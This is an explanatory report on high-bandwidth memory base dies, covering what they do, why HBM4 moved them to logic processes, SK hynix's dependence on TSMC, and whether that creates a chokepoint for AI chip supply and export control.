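# Foundry-made base dies in high-bandwidth memory as a chokepoint for AI chip supply and export control

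## What a base die does and why HBM4 moved it to logic processes

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of several memory chips, or dies, that sits right beside a processor and supplies it with data far faster than ordinary memory can. The leading accelerators (processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs) depend on it. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the world's supply. TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) projected that SK hynix would ship 59% of the 2025 total and the other two about 20% each.

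The demand comes from how language models write their answers, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token, the processor rereads the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. Patel, Xie and Bennett of the research firm SemiAnalysis point out in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025) that the processor usually spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

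The base die is the bottom chip of the stack. It passes data and commands between the memory dies above it and the processor beside it, but stores none of the data itself. Up to HBM3E, the previous generation, memory makers produced base dies on their own memory lines. For HBM4, which went into mass production in 2026, SK hynix buys the base die from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a manufacturer of chips that other companies design), and Samsung makes it on the logic lines of its own foundry division. So SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, now depends on Taiwan for a part it used to make itself, while the United States restricts which chips and memory can be exported to China. Whether this gives anyone new control over the supply of AI chips depends a good deal on what the base die does, which in standard HBM4 is less than one might expect.

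### From the interposer up

The processor and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet, usually of silicon, that carries very fine wiring. An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to its processor, and a circuit board cannot fit that many in the space. The stacks also have to be right at the processor's edge, because every extra millimetre of distance increases energy use and delay. Space along that edge is limited. Patel and colleagues note that memory usually gets two sides of the processor and other connections take the remaining two. The remaining way to add capacity is to make the stacks taller.

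The base die sits on the interposer. Its biggest block is the PHY, the circuits that physically send and receive signals, according to Samsung's August 2026 talk at the Hot Chips conference, which ServeTheHome covered live in *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A central area holds the through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that carry signals and power through the silicon to the dies above. *DL-PIM* (2025) also describes a region for test circuits and the ports that test equipment plugs into.

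Four, eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM dies sit on top of the base die, each 30 to 50 micrometres thick. DRAM, the ordinary kind of working memory, stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the next, and every DRAM die except the top one has its own TSVs. A whole twelve- or sixteen-layer HBM4 stack is 775 micrometres tall, about the thickness of an uncut silicon wafer.

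The term "logic die" can mislead because it describes the function of the base die, the bottom chip in an HBM stack, and not how it was made. Engineers used the term long before anyone made the chip on a logic process. It already appears in *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017), a dissertation on early HBM. The base die is also called the "buffer die" in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which describes an HBM2 stack, and the "B-die" in Samsung's slides.

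### One read, out and back

When the processor reads 32 bytes, the amount HBM4 delivers in a single access, the request first goes to the memory controller, a circuit that in standard HBM4 sits on the processor. The controller translates the address into a channel, a bank, a row and a column. An HBM4 stack has 32 channels that work independently, each split into two pseudo-channels. Each pseudo-channel contains banks, which are blocks of memory cells. The controller holds the request in a queue until the right bank is free.

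It then issues an "activate" command, which leaves through the processor's PHY, crosses the interposer and enters the PHY on the base die. The base die relays the command up that channel's TSVs to the right DRAM die, where it opens a row. The cells in the row release their charges into a line of sense amplifiers, which turn the faint signals into ones and zeros and hold them. A row holds far more data than a single read takes. In the HBM system described in the 2017 dissertation, a row held 2 kilobytes and a read took 64 bytes.

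After a fixed delay, the controller sends a second command, "read", which specifies the column. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek et al., 2025) describes the path the data then takes back through HBM4. The bank puts 256 bits (32 bytes) onto its own bus. They pass into a buffer that several banks share, then over a faster bus to a collecting point on the die, and then down the TSVs to the base die. The base die's PHY sends them across the interposer to the processor's PHY, and the controller checks them for errors.

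The base die has handled the request twice without changing it. Inside the DRAM die, the two buses run at roughly 0.5 and 1 gigahertz. Outside, those 256 bits travel on only 32 wires, so each wire must carry eight bits, which takes one nanosecond at 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The connection to the processor is therefore narrower and faster than the buses inside the memory. Nam and colleagues also show that the internal speed of DRAM has barely risen from one generation to the next, because raising it takes too much energy and area. Designers therefore get more bandwidth by adding wires or by running each wire faster, and in both cases the PHY on the base die must handle the increase.

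### The bandwidth sum

Bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes.

- HBM3E: 1,024 wires × 9.6 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,229 gigabytes per second, or about 1.23 terabytes per second (TB/s).
- HBM4: 2,048 wires × 8 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2.05 TB/s.

The first line uses the top HBM3E speed that Samsung (2026) gives in its HBM4 launch announcement. The second uses the standard that JEDEC, the industry's standards body, announced on Business Wire in April 2025. The standard doubled the number of wires and lowered the speed of each, but buyers wanted more wires and higher speeds. Samsung ships HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s per wire, or 3.0 TB/s by the same calculation, and says it can reach 13 Gb/s, or 3.3 TB/s. SK hynix reported more than 10 Gb/s in September 2025, according to TrendForce.

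At 9.6 Gb/s a bit lasts 104 trillionths of a second, and at 11.7 Gb/s it lasts 85. In that time the transistors in a driver have to pull the wire to its new voltage, and those in a receiver at the far end have to recognise it. HBM4 does this on twice as many data wires at once as HBM3E. Nam and colleagues also count 18 command wires for each HBM4 channel, which adds 576 per stack.

A DRAM process is poorly suited to this job. Memory makers tune it to pack capacitors tightly, which is why DRAM dies can host only simple computing circuits, according to *AMMA* (2026), a proposal for a memory-centred AI chip. A logic process, the kind used to make processors, has smaller, faster transistors and more metal layers for wiring. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) cite these advantages to explain Samsung's switch in *ISSCC 2026*, a review of that year's main chip-circuits conference. The extra metal layers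 help because thousands of signals have to travel sideways from the TSVs to the PHY without disturbing one another. Micron still uses a memory process for its HBM4 base die and meets the standard, so Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* overstates the difficulty when it calls proper routing of a 2,048-bit base die on a DRAM process "close to impossible". However, Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, judges Micron's result slower than those of its two rivals.

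Power may be the harder limit. GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, says the PHY on the processor's side uses 6 watts for HBM3E and 9 watts for HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4 that the industry expects in 2027. HBM4E moves 2.5 times as much data as HBM3E, so the PHY uses about 40% less energy per bit but 50% more power in total. The base die has matching circuits at its end of the wires, underneath a stack of DRAM, which tolerates heat poorly. DRAM cells leak charge and need regular refreshing. Above 85°C they have to be refreshed twice as often, which leaves less time for reads and writes.

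Lowering the voltage is the main remedy, because the energy needed to switch a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Samsung cut the supply for its data signals from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4, which by that rule alone reduces switching energy to 46% of its previous level. TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* claims that putting memory base dies on its logic processes improves efficiency by 1.5 to 2 times, which agrees fairly well with this rough estimate. But lower voltage also slows transistors, and those made on a memory process are already slow, so a base die made on one has trouble delivering both the energy saving and the speed.

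The move to a logic process also brought benefits that have little to do with bandwidth. The DRAM-process base die in Samsung's HBM3E had room for a self-test circuit with a small set of fixed patterns. Ahmad and colleagues report that the circuit in Samsung's HBM4 can generate any pattern at full speed. This helps engineers find weak stacks before they reach a customer.

A logic process could also let the base die take over work from the processor. Yogananda and Li (2026), in *Beyond Host-Side Control*, simulated moving the memory controller from the processor to the base die in stages. Moving only the refresh work adds 0.24 square millimetres and 0.12 watts to the base die and does not reduce bandwidth. Moving the whole controller, and replacing the 2,048-bit connection with a narrower and faster link, frees nearly 17 square millimetres on the processor and 61% of the edge that each stack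 occupies. It also adds about 7 square millimetres of circuitry to the base die and some 20 nanoseconds of delay. These estimates are for a custom base die, designed for a particular customer's processor. In its standard HBM, Samsung confines the base die to data transfer and testing, and most of that die is plain wiring.

### Twelve nanometres or five

Logic processes come in generations, or nodes, with names such as 12 nm and 5 nm. A smaller number means a newer process, though it no longer measures a feature on the chip. At a symposium in May 2024, TSMC presented two nodes for HBM4 base dies: N12FFC+, a low-cost descendant of its old 16 nm process, and N5, then used for high-end processors. *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* (Shilov, 2024) reports the comparison between them.

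| | N12FFC+ | N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the same circuit | 1 | 0.39 |
| Speed at equal power | 1 | 1.55 |
| Power at equal speed | 1 | 0.35 |

TSMC planned the two nodes for different purposes. It expected N12FFC+ to be good enough for stacks of twelve or sixteen layers that sit beside a processor on an interposer and deliver over 2 TB/s. N5 allowed connections only 6 to 9 micrometres apart, fine enough to bond a memory stack directly on top of a processor. Tom's Hardware reported that at TSMC's European forum in November 2025, neither TSMC nor its partners mentioned N5 base dies for direct stacking.

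SK hynix's standard HBM4 has a 12 nm base die. TSMC lists N12 as its process for HBM4 and plans a 3 nm process for custom HBM4E. TrendForce cites a Korean press report that the HBM4 SK hynix supplies to Nvidia this year contains a 12 nm TSMC die. Samsung chose its own 4 nm process. *AMMA* and other sources claim that base dies move to 5 nm or below with HBM4, which is true of Samsung but not of SK hynix, the biggest supplier.

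A buyer might choose the older node because N5's smaller circuit area, 0.39 in the table, is worth less on a base die than on a processor. A base die has to support the DRAM dies above it, so their size largely determines its own. Shrinking the circuits therefore leaves the die about as big, with more empty silicon. A buyer of N5 would pay a newer node's price for nearly the same area, gaining lower power and spare room that standard HBM4 has little use for. Ahmad and colleagues describe Samsung's 4 nm die as the costlier choice, even with an in-house discount. They also found its pin speeds the best that any of the three makers had shown. It is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from the base die, because Samsung also used a newer generation of DRAM.

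This matters for supply because a 12 nm-class process is mature technology, far from the leading-edge processes where TSMC has hardly any competition.

### Who performs each step

An HBM stack and the accelerator around it come together in roughly this order.

1. The memory makers fabricate DRAM wafers: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American company whose main DRAM plants are in Japan and Taiwan.
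2. The same companies add the TSVs. They etch holes, fill them with metal, grind the wafer down from the back until the metal shows, and put bumps on both faces. Patel and colleagues identify the tools for this step as the main bottleneck in turning ordinary memory capacity into HBM.
3. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the base dies for SK hynix. Samsung's foundry division makes Samsung's in South Korea, and Micron makes its own.
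4. The memory makers stack the DRAM dies on the base die and bond them. SK hynix melts all the bumps in one go and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron press the layers together one at a time with a film in between.
5. The memory maker tests the stack and sells it as a finished component, which Micron calls a "known good stacked die".
6. TSMC fabricates the processor, in the case of Nvidia's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.
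7. TSMC joins processor and stacks on the interposer. This is advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version of it has the name CoWoS. TSMC (2025) lists packaging plants at Chiayi and Tainan, both in Taiwan, in its annual report.

A base die for SK hynix thus travels from Taiwan to South Korea and, if the finished stack is for an Nvidia accelerator, usually back to Taiwan. The stack is worth much more than the base die, and one failed bond can ruin all the good DRAM in it. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks with eight bonds will be good, compared with 89% for twelve bonds and 85% for sixteen. Memory makers therefore have strong reasons to want base dies of proven quality and to be slow to try a new supplier's.

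### Four tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few can perform, that is slow to replace, and that someone can interrupt or control. The HBM industry saw a small example in April 2025. Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, had been SK hynix's only supplier of the machines that attach one die to the next, until SK hynix placed a large order with a competitor, Hanwha. Hanmi then withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them SK hynix would have had to stop shipping within months, perhaps weeks. Hanwha had not yet delivered its machines, and ASMPT's machines did not work for SK hynix's twelve-layer HBM3E. The engineers returned after SK hynix gave Hanmi a small order.

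That episode raises most of the questions to ask about any step. One is concentration, meaning how many companies can do the work today at the quality and volume customers need. In that episode, Hanmi was the only one. Two companies, TSMC and Samsung, make HBM4 base dies on a logic process, and Samsung uses its dies in its own stacks.

An accelerator maker that loses one supplier's stacks might buy another's, or a memory maker might put a different base die under the same DRAM. An SK hynix executive told Reuters that switching suppliers is becoming difficult because HBM4 products now include a customer-specific base die (Yang and Lee, 2025, *SK Hynix says readying HBM4 production as it seeks to retain lead*). SK hynix leads the market and benefits if buyers believe this. The claim applies most to custom base dies, since stacks that follow the JEDEC standard still share a common interface.

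Time to replace is the test that people most often guess at. According to 3DTested, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip on a new process, then one or two more to qualify it and reach high volume, for a total of three to five years. Wei was talking about the most advanced processes and had an incentive to stress the difficulty of leaving TSMC, so the figure is better treated as an upper limit for a 12 nm base die.

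The last test is whether the government that wants to use a chokepoint has legal power over the company that occupies it. Hanmi's hold on SK hynix was only commercial, and it ended with a purchase order. In this field, American legal power matters most. Its basic instrument is the export licence, a permit from the Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a particular destination or buyer. The department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations. Exporters need a licence to send them goods under US control, and officials often start by presuming that they will refuse it. XMC and SJSemi, the Chinese companies that make and package memory for Huawei's HBM effort, are both on the list. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, sold SJSemi more than $17 million of chips without a licence and received what Patel and colleagues call "a slap on the wrist".

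The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to specified goods made outside the United States if their production relied on American technology or software, or on equipment derived from either. TSMC and Samsung both use American machines in their plants, so Washington can write a rule that applies to a base die made in Taiwan, stacked in South Korea and sold to a buyer in a third country.

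## SK hynix's HBM4 and its dependence on TSMC in Taiwan

SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would develop HBM4 with TSMC. The companies had signed a memorandum of understanding on next-generation HBM and the packaging that joins memory to processors. Such a memorandum is normally a statement of intent, not a supply contract. According to the announcement carried by TechPowerUp, the companies would start with the base die. SK hynix (2024) planned to mass-produce HBM4 from 2026.

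The Korean newspaper Maeil Business described the partnership as an "AI Semiconductor Alliance" and a united front against Samsung, which competes with both companies. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC and SK Hynix team up for HBM4 co-production* doubted that the two were uniting against Samsung. TSMC also works with Samsung and Micron on packaging and would gain little by making their memory harder to use. The simpler explanation is that TSMC had logic processes that SK hynix lacked. 张, in *时隔两年再会面，SK海力士与台积电掌门谈HBM和先进封装领域的合作*, also reports that customers kept asking for more functions in the base die. Standard HBM4 has few such functions, so this demand probably had more to do with later custom versions.

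SK hynix now advertises that TSMC makes its HBM4 base dies. At TSMC's symposium in California in April 2026, the label on SK hynix's 16-layer HBM4 included the words "Powered by base die in TSMC advanced logic" (SK hynix, 2026). "Advanced logic" here refers to TSMC's 12 nm process.

TrendForce found in June 2026 that SK hynix, in its first year of HBM4 production, had trouble aligning the memory's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Such a fault can come from the base die, the DRAM or the package. During the delay, SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary memory for servers and phones. By October it had raised its target for HBM4 yield, the share of units that work, because output had exceeded the original plan (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*).

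Samsung gained from the delay. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year earlier. Samsung rose from 15% to 33%, and Micron had 18%. The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein estimated this indirectly, from the exports of the Korean provinces where each company has its plants, and SK hynix's exports nearly doubled in the last month of the quarter. It is therefore uncertain which company leads, though the gap has clearly narrowed.

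Most HBM revenue in the second quarter still came from HBM3E, for which SK hynix makes its own base dies, so neither figure measures how much HBM depends on TSMC's. SK hynix expects HBM4 to pass HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Bernstein's estimate would put SK hynix at about 38% of the market if Micron kept its 18%. If SK hynix has between 38% and 50% of the market and gets a little over half of its HBM revenue from HBM4, TSMC's base dies would be in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's HBM by value. That fraction will grow as HBM4 replaces HBM3E, and again when Micron moves to TSMC for HBM4E.

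### The route through Korea

Besides making the base die's transistors, TSMC forms its through-silicon vias (TSVs) and adds its metal wiring, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Holding the Fate of Samsung and SK HBM Simultaneously*, an early account that expected TSMC to use a 7 nm process. SK hynix receives the dies as whole wafers and tests them at its own plants before stacking.

*NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2* (陳, 2026) describes how the memory returns to TSMC for a later Nvidia design. The HBM4 in Rubin, the accelerator Nvidia introduced in 2026, follows the same route, so a stoppage at TSMC can interrupt the work both before and after the stacking in Korea.

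Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports by value in September 2026, and Bernstein believes that SK hynix sent a large part of them. Intel has packaging plants in Malaysia, and 张 reports that SK hynix has begun testing its HBM with Intel's alternative to CoWoS. Export statistics show only where a shipment went first, so these stacks may have gone to Intel, to another packaging company or to a warehouse. They are still a sign that the last step, packaging, may be starting to depend less on Taiwan, even as HBM4 has newly come to depend on Taiwan for its base dies.

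### How far one wafer goes

The number of base dies on a standard 300 mm wafer depends mainly on their area. *NOVA* (2026), a proposal for computing inside memory stacks, uses 140.8 square millimetres as the size of a standard HBM4 chip. The figure comes from a description of HBM4 with a 4 nm base die, so it is only an approximation for SK hynix's 12 nm base die. The two base dies should be close in size because the DRAM dies stacked on them are.

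A common approximation divides the wafer's area by the die's area and then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, it gives

πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 502 − 56 = 446 dies.

If SK hynix's die were 10% larger or smaller, the result would be about 403 or 499.

Nvidia specifies 288 gigabytes of HBM4 for Rubin, or eight twelve-layer stacks of 36 gigabytes each. Each stack needs one base die, so a wafer of 446 base dies would supply 55 processors if there were no losses, but some losses are certain. If 90% of the base dies work and 89% of the stacks survive their twelve bonds, about 357 good stacks remain, enough for 44 processors.

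On these assumptions, the base dies for a million Rubin processors would need about 22,400 wafers, or fewer than 1,900 a month over a year. TSMC designed its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses the same class of process, for about 55,000 wafers a month. Even if SK hynix supplied the memory for five million processors a year, the base dies would need about 9,300 wafers a month, around a sixth of that plant's designed capacity.

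Each stack also contains twelve DRAM dies of about the same size as the base die, so for every wafer from TSMC, SK hynix must process around twelve of its own, or more if DRAM yields are lower. The shortage is in this DRAM production. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. To relieve the shortage, it is bringing M15X, its new DRAM plant in South Korea, to full capacity.

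Packaging capacity is also short. 张 puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 115,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and about 170,000 in 2027, which is still below demand. An interposer that holds eight stacks and two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each must measure at least 2,700 square millimetres. No more than about 18 fit on a wafer, so a million Rubin processors would need at least 55,000 packaging wafers, more than twice the number of base-die wafers.

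TSMC's supply of base dies does not currently limit how much HBM4 SK hynix can sell. SK hynix still depends on TSMC, however, because it could not finish any HBM4 stacks without those dies, no matter how much DRAM it had.

The DRAM shortage increases the number of base dies SK hynix needs. Some customers are asking for fewer layers in each stack so that they can equip more processors, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Nvidia is reportedly one of them. With 1,200 good DRAM dies, SK hynix can build 100 twelve-layer stacks or 150 eight-layer stacks. The eight-layer stacks need 50% more base dies for the same amount of DRAM.

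### Which TSMC plants could make them

Neither SK hynix nor TSMC appears to have said publicly which plant makes SK hynix's base dies. Taiwan is the natural assumption because most of TSMC's capacity and nearly all of its advanced packaging are there, but some of its plants elsewhere also run suitable processes. The details below are from TSMC's announcements up to early 2026.

| TSMC site | 12 nm class | 5 nm class | 3 nm class |
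|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | in production | in production | in production |
| Nanjing, China | in production | none | none |
| Kumamoto, Japan | within the range of the first plant, open since late 2024 | none | planned for the second plant |
| Dresden, Germany | planned for late 2027 | none | none |
| Arizona, United States | none | in production (4 nm) | planned for the second half of 2027 |

None of TSMC's overseas plants is known to make HBM base dies. The Arizona plant's oldest process is 4 nm, so SK hynix would have to redesign its current HBM4 base die before TSMC could make it there. Kumamoto is a better match because it makes chips in the 12 to 28 nm range, for cameras and cars. Japan is also an easier location for a sensitive part than Nanjing, where TSMC needs American permission to bring in equipment.

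A line for ordinary 12 nm chips would also need the tools that etch and fill TSVs. SK hynix and its customers would then have to qualify dies from the new plant. Moving an existing design to another plant with the same process should still be far quicker than the three to five years C.C. Wei gave for moving to a new process. It might take well under a year if the tools are already in place; otherwise, the timing would probably depend on when they could be delivered.

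The best-known estimates of the cost of a Taiwan disruption cover all the island's chips, and most are no help in assessing a part as small as SK hynix's base dies. But Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, calculated in 2021 that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace all of Taiwan's foundries. That total includes the most advanced plants, which are the hardest to copy. Base die production, at a few thousand wafers a month on a 12 nm process, would be among the easiest to move.

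SK hynix plans to use 3 nm base dies for HBM4E. The move to 3 nm rules out TSMC's first Kumamoto plant and its Dresden plant as production sites, but makes Arizona a candidate from 2027.

### Whether the base die adds to dependence on Taiwan

TSMC already makes and packages most leading accelerators in Taiwan, including Nvidia's. If production there stopped, Nvidia would have no new processors and nowhere to package processors with memory. On this view, it hardly matters that the memory now also contains a part made in Taiwan.

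That is correct for Rubin. Each accelerator needs a processor, a package and a set of HBM stacks, so the scarcest of these limits output. A complete halt in Taiwan would reduce the supply of new processors and CoWoS packaging to almost nothing, and losing the base dies too would not reduce accelerator output further. A halt would have limited output of Nvidia's earlier HBM3E accelerators in the same way, even though SK hynix made every part of those stacks in Korea.

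SK hynix's dependence on TSMC could matter more for a processor made outside Taiwan. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell processors from Arizona in October 2025, but those processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Samsung or Intel made and packaged a processor elsewhere and used SK hynix's HBM4, the base die would be the only Taiwanese part in the product, and a halt in Taiwan would still stop its supply.

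That buyer could turn instead to Samsung, which makes its base dies in South Korea and had a third of the HBM market in mid-2026. Samsung's stacks normally go mainly to processors made by TSMC. During a halt, TSMC would stop supplying those processors, and the memory meant for them would be available to other buyers. Accelerators made and packaged outside Taiwan would exhaust Samsung's supply only if they used about a third of the world's HBM, and they now use far less. Chinese accelerators are the largest group of these, and US rules keep advanced HBM from their makers.

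Samsung's memory would not be a perfect replacement, because HBM4 stacks that follow the same JEDEC standard can still need months of testing with a particular processor. Nvidia uses more than one supplier, but the designer of a smaller accelerator may have qualified only SK hynix. Even with working processors and packaging outside Taiwan, that company could have no usable memory until the tests were complete. Micron would help less than one might expect from its market share, because part of its DRAM comes from Taiwan and TSMC will make its base dies for HBM4E.

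This case should become more common towards the end of the decade. SK hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack HBM from 2028, and the American company Amkor plans to package chips in Arizona from about the same time. An American accelerator could then have its processor made, its HBM stacked and its chips packaged in the United States, using DRAM from South Korea. If the base dies still came from Taiwan, that dependence would undo much of what the investment was meant to achieve. TSMC could avoid this by making the base dies in Arizona, where it will have a suitable process for HBM4E.

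### Stockpiles and the length of a halt

A stock of finished HBM would protect buyers against trouble at any step of production, but there is little HBM to store. DRAM inventories at SK hynix and its customers were already extremely low in late 2025, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*, and demand has since risen well above supply. A customer that set stacks aside now would have to leave processors without memory.

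Base dies are much easier to stockpile, because they are not the part in short supply. Half a year's supply for a million Rubin processors annually would be about 11,200 wafers, which would fill around 450 of the usual 25-wafer boxes. Even at a deliberately high $20,000 a wafer, they would cost $224 million. Half a year's supply for five million processors annually would cost about $1.1 billion, less than 2% of SK hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. The main risk is that SK hynix would have to write off the stock if it changed the design, and HBM4E will need a new base die within about a year.

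Neither SK hynix nor TSMC publishes the size of its base-die stock, so how long HBM4 production in Korea could continue after a halt in Taiwan can only be estimated. SK hynix could keep stacking until its base dies ran out, and shipments would then continue for as long as assembly and testing took. If it had four weeks of stock, and assembly and testing took another four, deliveries would continue for about two months. With six months of stock, they would continue for about seven. These figures are assumptions, but they show that how long deliveries lasted would depend largely on the stock.

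In a complete halt, TSMC's packaging lines would stop at once, but because of this delay, SK hynix's plants would keep producing finished HBM4 for weeks. The stacks would pile up in Korea, except those for customers with packaging elsewhere, and a larger reserve of base dies would only add to the surplus.

Recovery would follow a similar pattern. A 12 nm wafer takes roughly two to three months to process, followed by shipping and stacking. Rubin's processors would take longer because their 3 nm process has many more steps. If all the plants restarted on the same day, new base dies would probably reach Korea before new processors reached the packaging line.

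The base die matters most in short or local interruptions. A fire, a contaminated chemical or a power failure could close the plant that makes the base dies but leave the processor and packaging plants running. TSMC would then have processors ready for memory that SK hynix could not complete. When SK hynix made its own base dies, an accident in Korea could have had this effect but one in Taiwan could not, so the move to TSMC has shifted a risk between countries as much as it has added one. A modest reserve of base dies works well against such interruptions because the rest of the chain is still operating.

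A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, two weeks before SK hynix announced the agreement. TSMC reported that it had to scrap some wafers, but that its equipment was fully working again by the end of the third day (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). If SK hynix had even a few weeks of base dies in stock, it would not need to slow its stacking lines for an interruption that short.

A halt that outlasted the stock would hurt SK hynix's customers more than SK hynix itself. Bernstein's $7.6 billion for the third quarter is only about a tenth of the company's revenue, because the prices of ordinary memory have risen so far. SK hynix could start more wafers of server memory, as it did during the HBM4 delay, or build more HBM3E on its own base dies, though the DRAM dies it had already made for HBM4 would have to wait. Its customers could not use HBM3E stacks in processors designed for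 HBM4, because those stacks have half as many data wires.

Taiwan's government or TSMC could also interrupt the supply on purpose. Taiwan's export law now covers the base die that SK hynix needs for every HBM4 stack, which gives the government legal leverage over Korean memory that it did not have before. TSMC has gained commercial leverage, but it would hurt itself by withholding base dies, because it needs SK hynix's stacks to complete the processors on its own packaging lines, and its largest customers would be the first to suffer. A dispute over price is more likely than a refusal to deliver. SK hynix has reportedly considered Intel as a second source for HBM4E base dies, and TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) gives TSMC's rising charges as one of the reasons.

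## HBM4 base dies made outside TSMC

An accelerator maker that wants HBM4 without a TSMC base die can buy complete stacks from Samsung or Micron, which make their own base dies. Both companies shipped HBM4 in volume in 2026, which is solid evidence that buyers can do without TSMC's dies. To replace TSMC, SK hynix would need another factory to make a base die of SK hynix's own design. It cannot simply put a competitor's base die under its DRAM, because the JEDEC standard fixes the connections between a stack and its processor, but each memory maker arranges the wiring inside the stack in its own way. The evidence that SK hynix might replace TSMC is much weaker, mainly a newspaper report that the company denies.

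### Samsung's 4 nm die

Samsung moved its HBM4 base die to a 4 nm FinFET process in 2024, according to a TrendForce notice that I-Connect007 carried in September 2025. FinFET transistors, part of which stands up from the silicon like a fin, switch faster and leak less current than flat ones. Samsung announced mass production and the first shipments of HBM4 on 12 February 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics begins HBM4 shipping for 1st time* (2026), its chip division had avoided announcing HBM news for more than a year because poor yields had held back its HBM3E.

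Samsung ships HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s, 46% above the JEDEC standard, but SemiAnalysis still placed Samsung behind SK hynix in reliability and stability in early 2026.

It is less clear when Nvidia approved the part. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Plants the HBM4 Flag First... World's First Mass Shipments to Nvidia* treated the February shipments as a victory in the contest to supply Nvidia. Samsung's technology chief, Jae-hyeok Song, called customer feedback "very satisfactory", according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Asked for Faster Delivery... Samsung Was Already Ready* (2026). But in June, Digital Today still reported a growing possibility that Samsung would supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform built around the Rubin accelerator. Both accounts may be right, because a customer can take early shipments before it finishes testing. Samsung would struggle to reach Bernstein's estimate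 of its third-quarter HBM revenue without large sales to Nvidia. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI processors, has also announced that it is working with Samsung on memory for its accelerators.

Samsung said in February that it expected its HBM sales to more than triple in 2026, Digital Today reported. Samsung (2026) reported on 30 July that its foundry division's second-quarter earnings, before provisions for staff incentives, had improved significantly thanks to "HBM base-die demand and strong orders from customers in the U.S."

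So far, customers can apparently get a Samsung base die only by buying a Samsung stack. SamMobile (2026) identifies the buyer of the base dies as Samsung's own memory division. TrendForce took Samsung's sentence to mean that customers in the Americas were ordering base dies, which would make Samsung a direct competitor to TSMC in selling them to other companies, but the sentence lists base dies and American orders as separate causes.

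Samsung plans to sell more base dies from its 4 nm lines in the second half of 2026, along with LPUs (processors specialised for running language models). Like SK hynix's, Samsung's base dies need relatively few wafers, but other customers want the same lines. *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon* (Chen, 2026) describes Samsung's foundry as picking up orders that the leading-edge market has no capacity left to fill. Samsung has good reason to serve its own memory division first, because each base die allows it to sell a memory stack worth many times more than the die.

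Samsung would be the obvious second foundry for SK hynix on technical grounds, because it is the only company besides TSMC that already makes HBM4 base dies on a logic process. But SK hynix would have to give its closest competitor the die's design, and its orders would reveal how much HBM it planned to sell. It would also depend on Samsung for an essential part.

### Micron's die from its own lines

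Micron kept base die production in-house for HBM4, and many observers expected this to make its memory slower. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* reported early plans for about 6.4 Gb/s per wire, or 1.64 TB/s per stack, which is below the standard that JEDEC later adopted. In its *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held in June, Micron promised more than 2 TB/s, or about 8 Gb/s per wire.

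Nvidia then raised the speed required for Rubin to above 11 Gb/s in the third quarter of 2025, according to a TrendForce notice carried by I-Connect007. That September, Micron announced in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it had shipped HBM4 samples with speeds over 11 Gb/s and bandwidth above 2.8 TB/s. It was responding to rumours that it had designed the part for only 8 Gb/s. TrendForce traced those rumours to the Korean press in *Micron Counters HBM4 Speed Doubts with 11+ Gbps* (2025).

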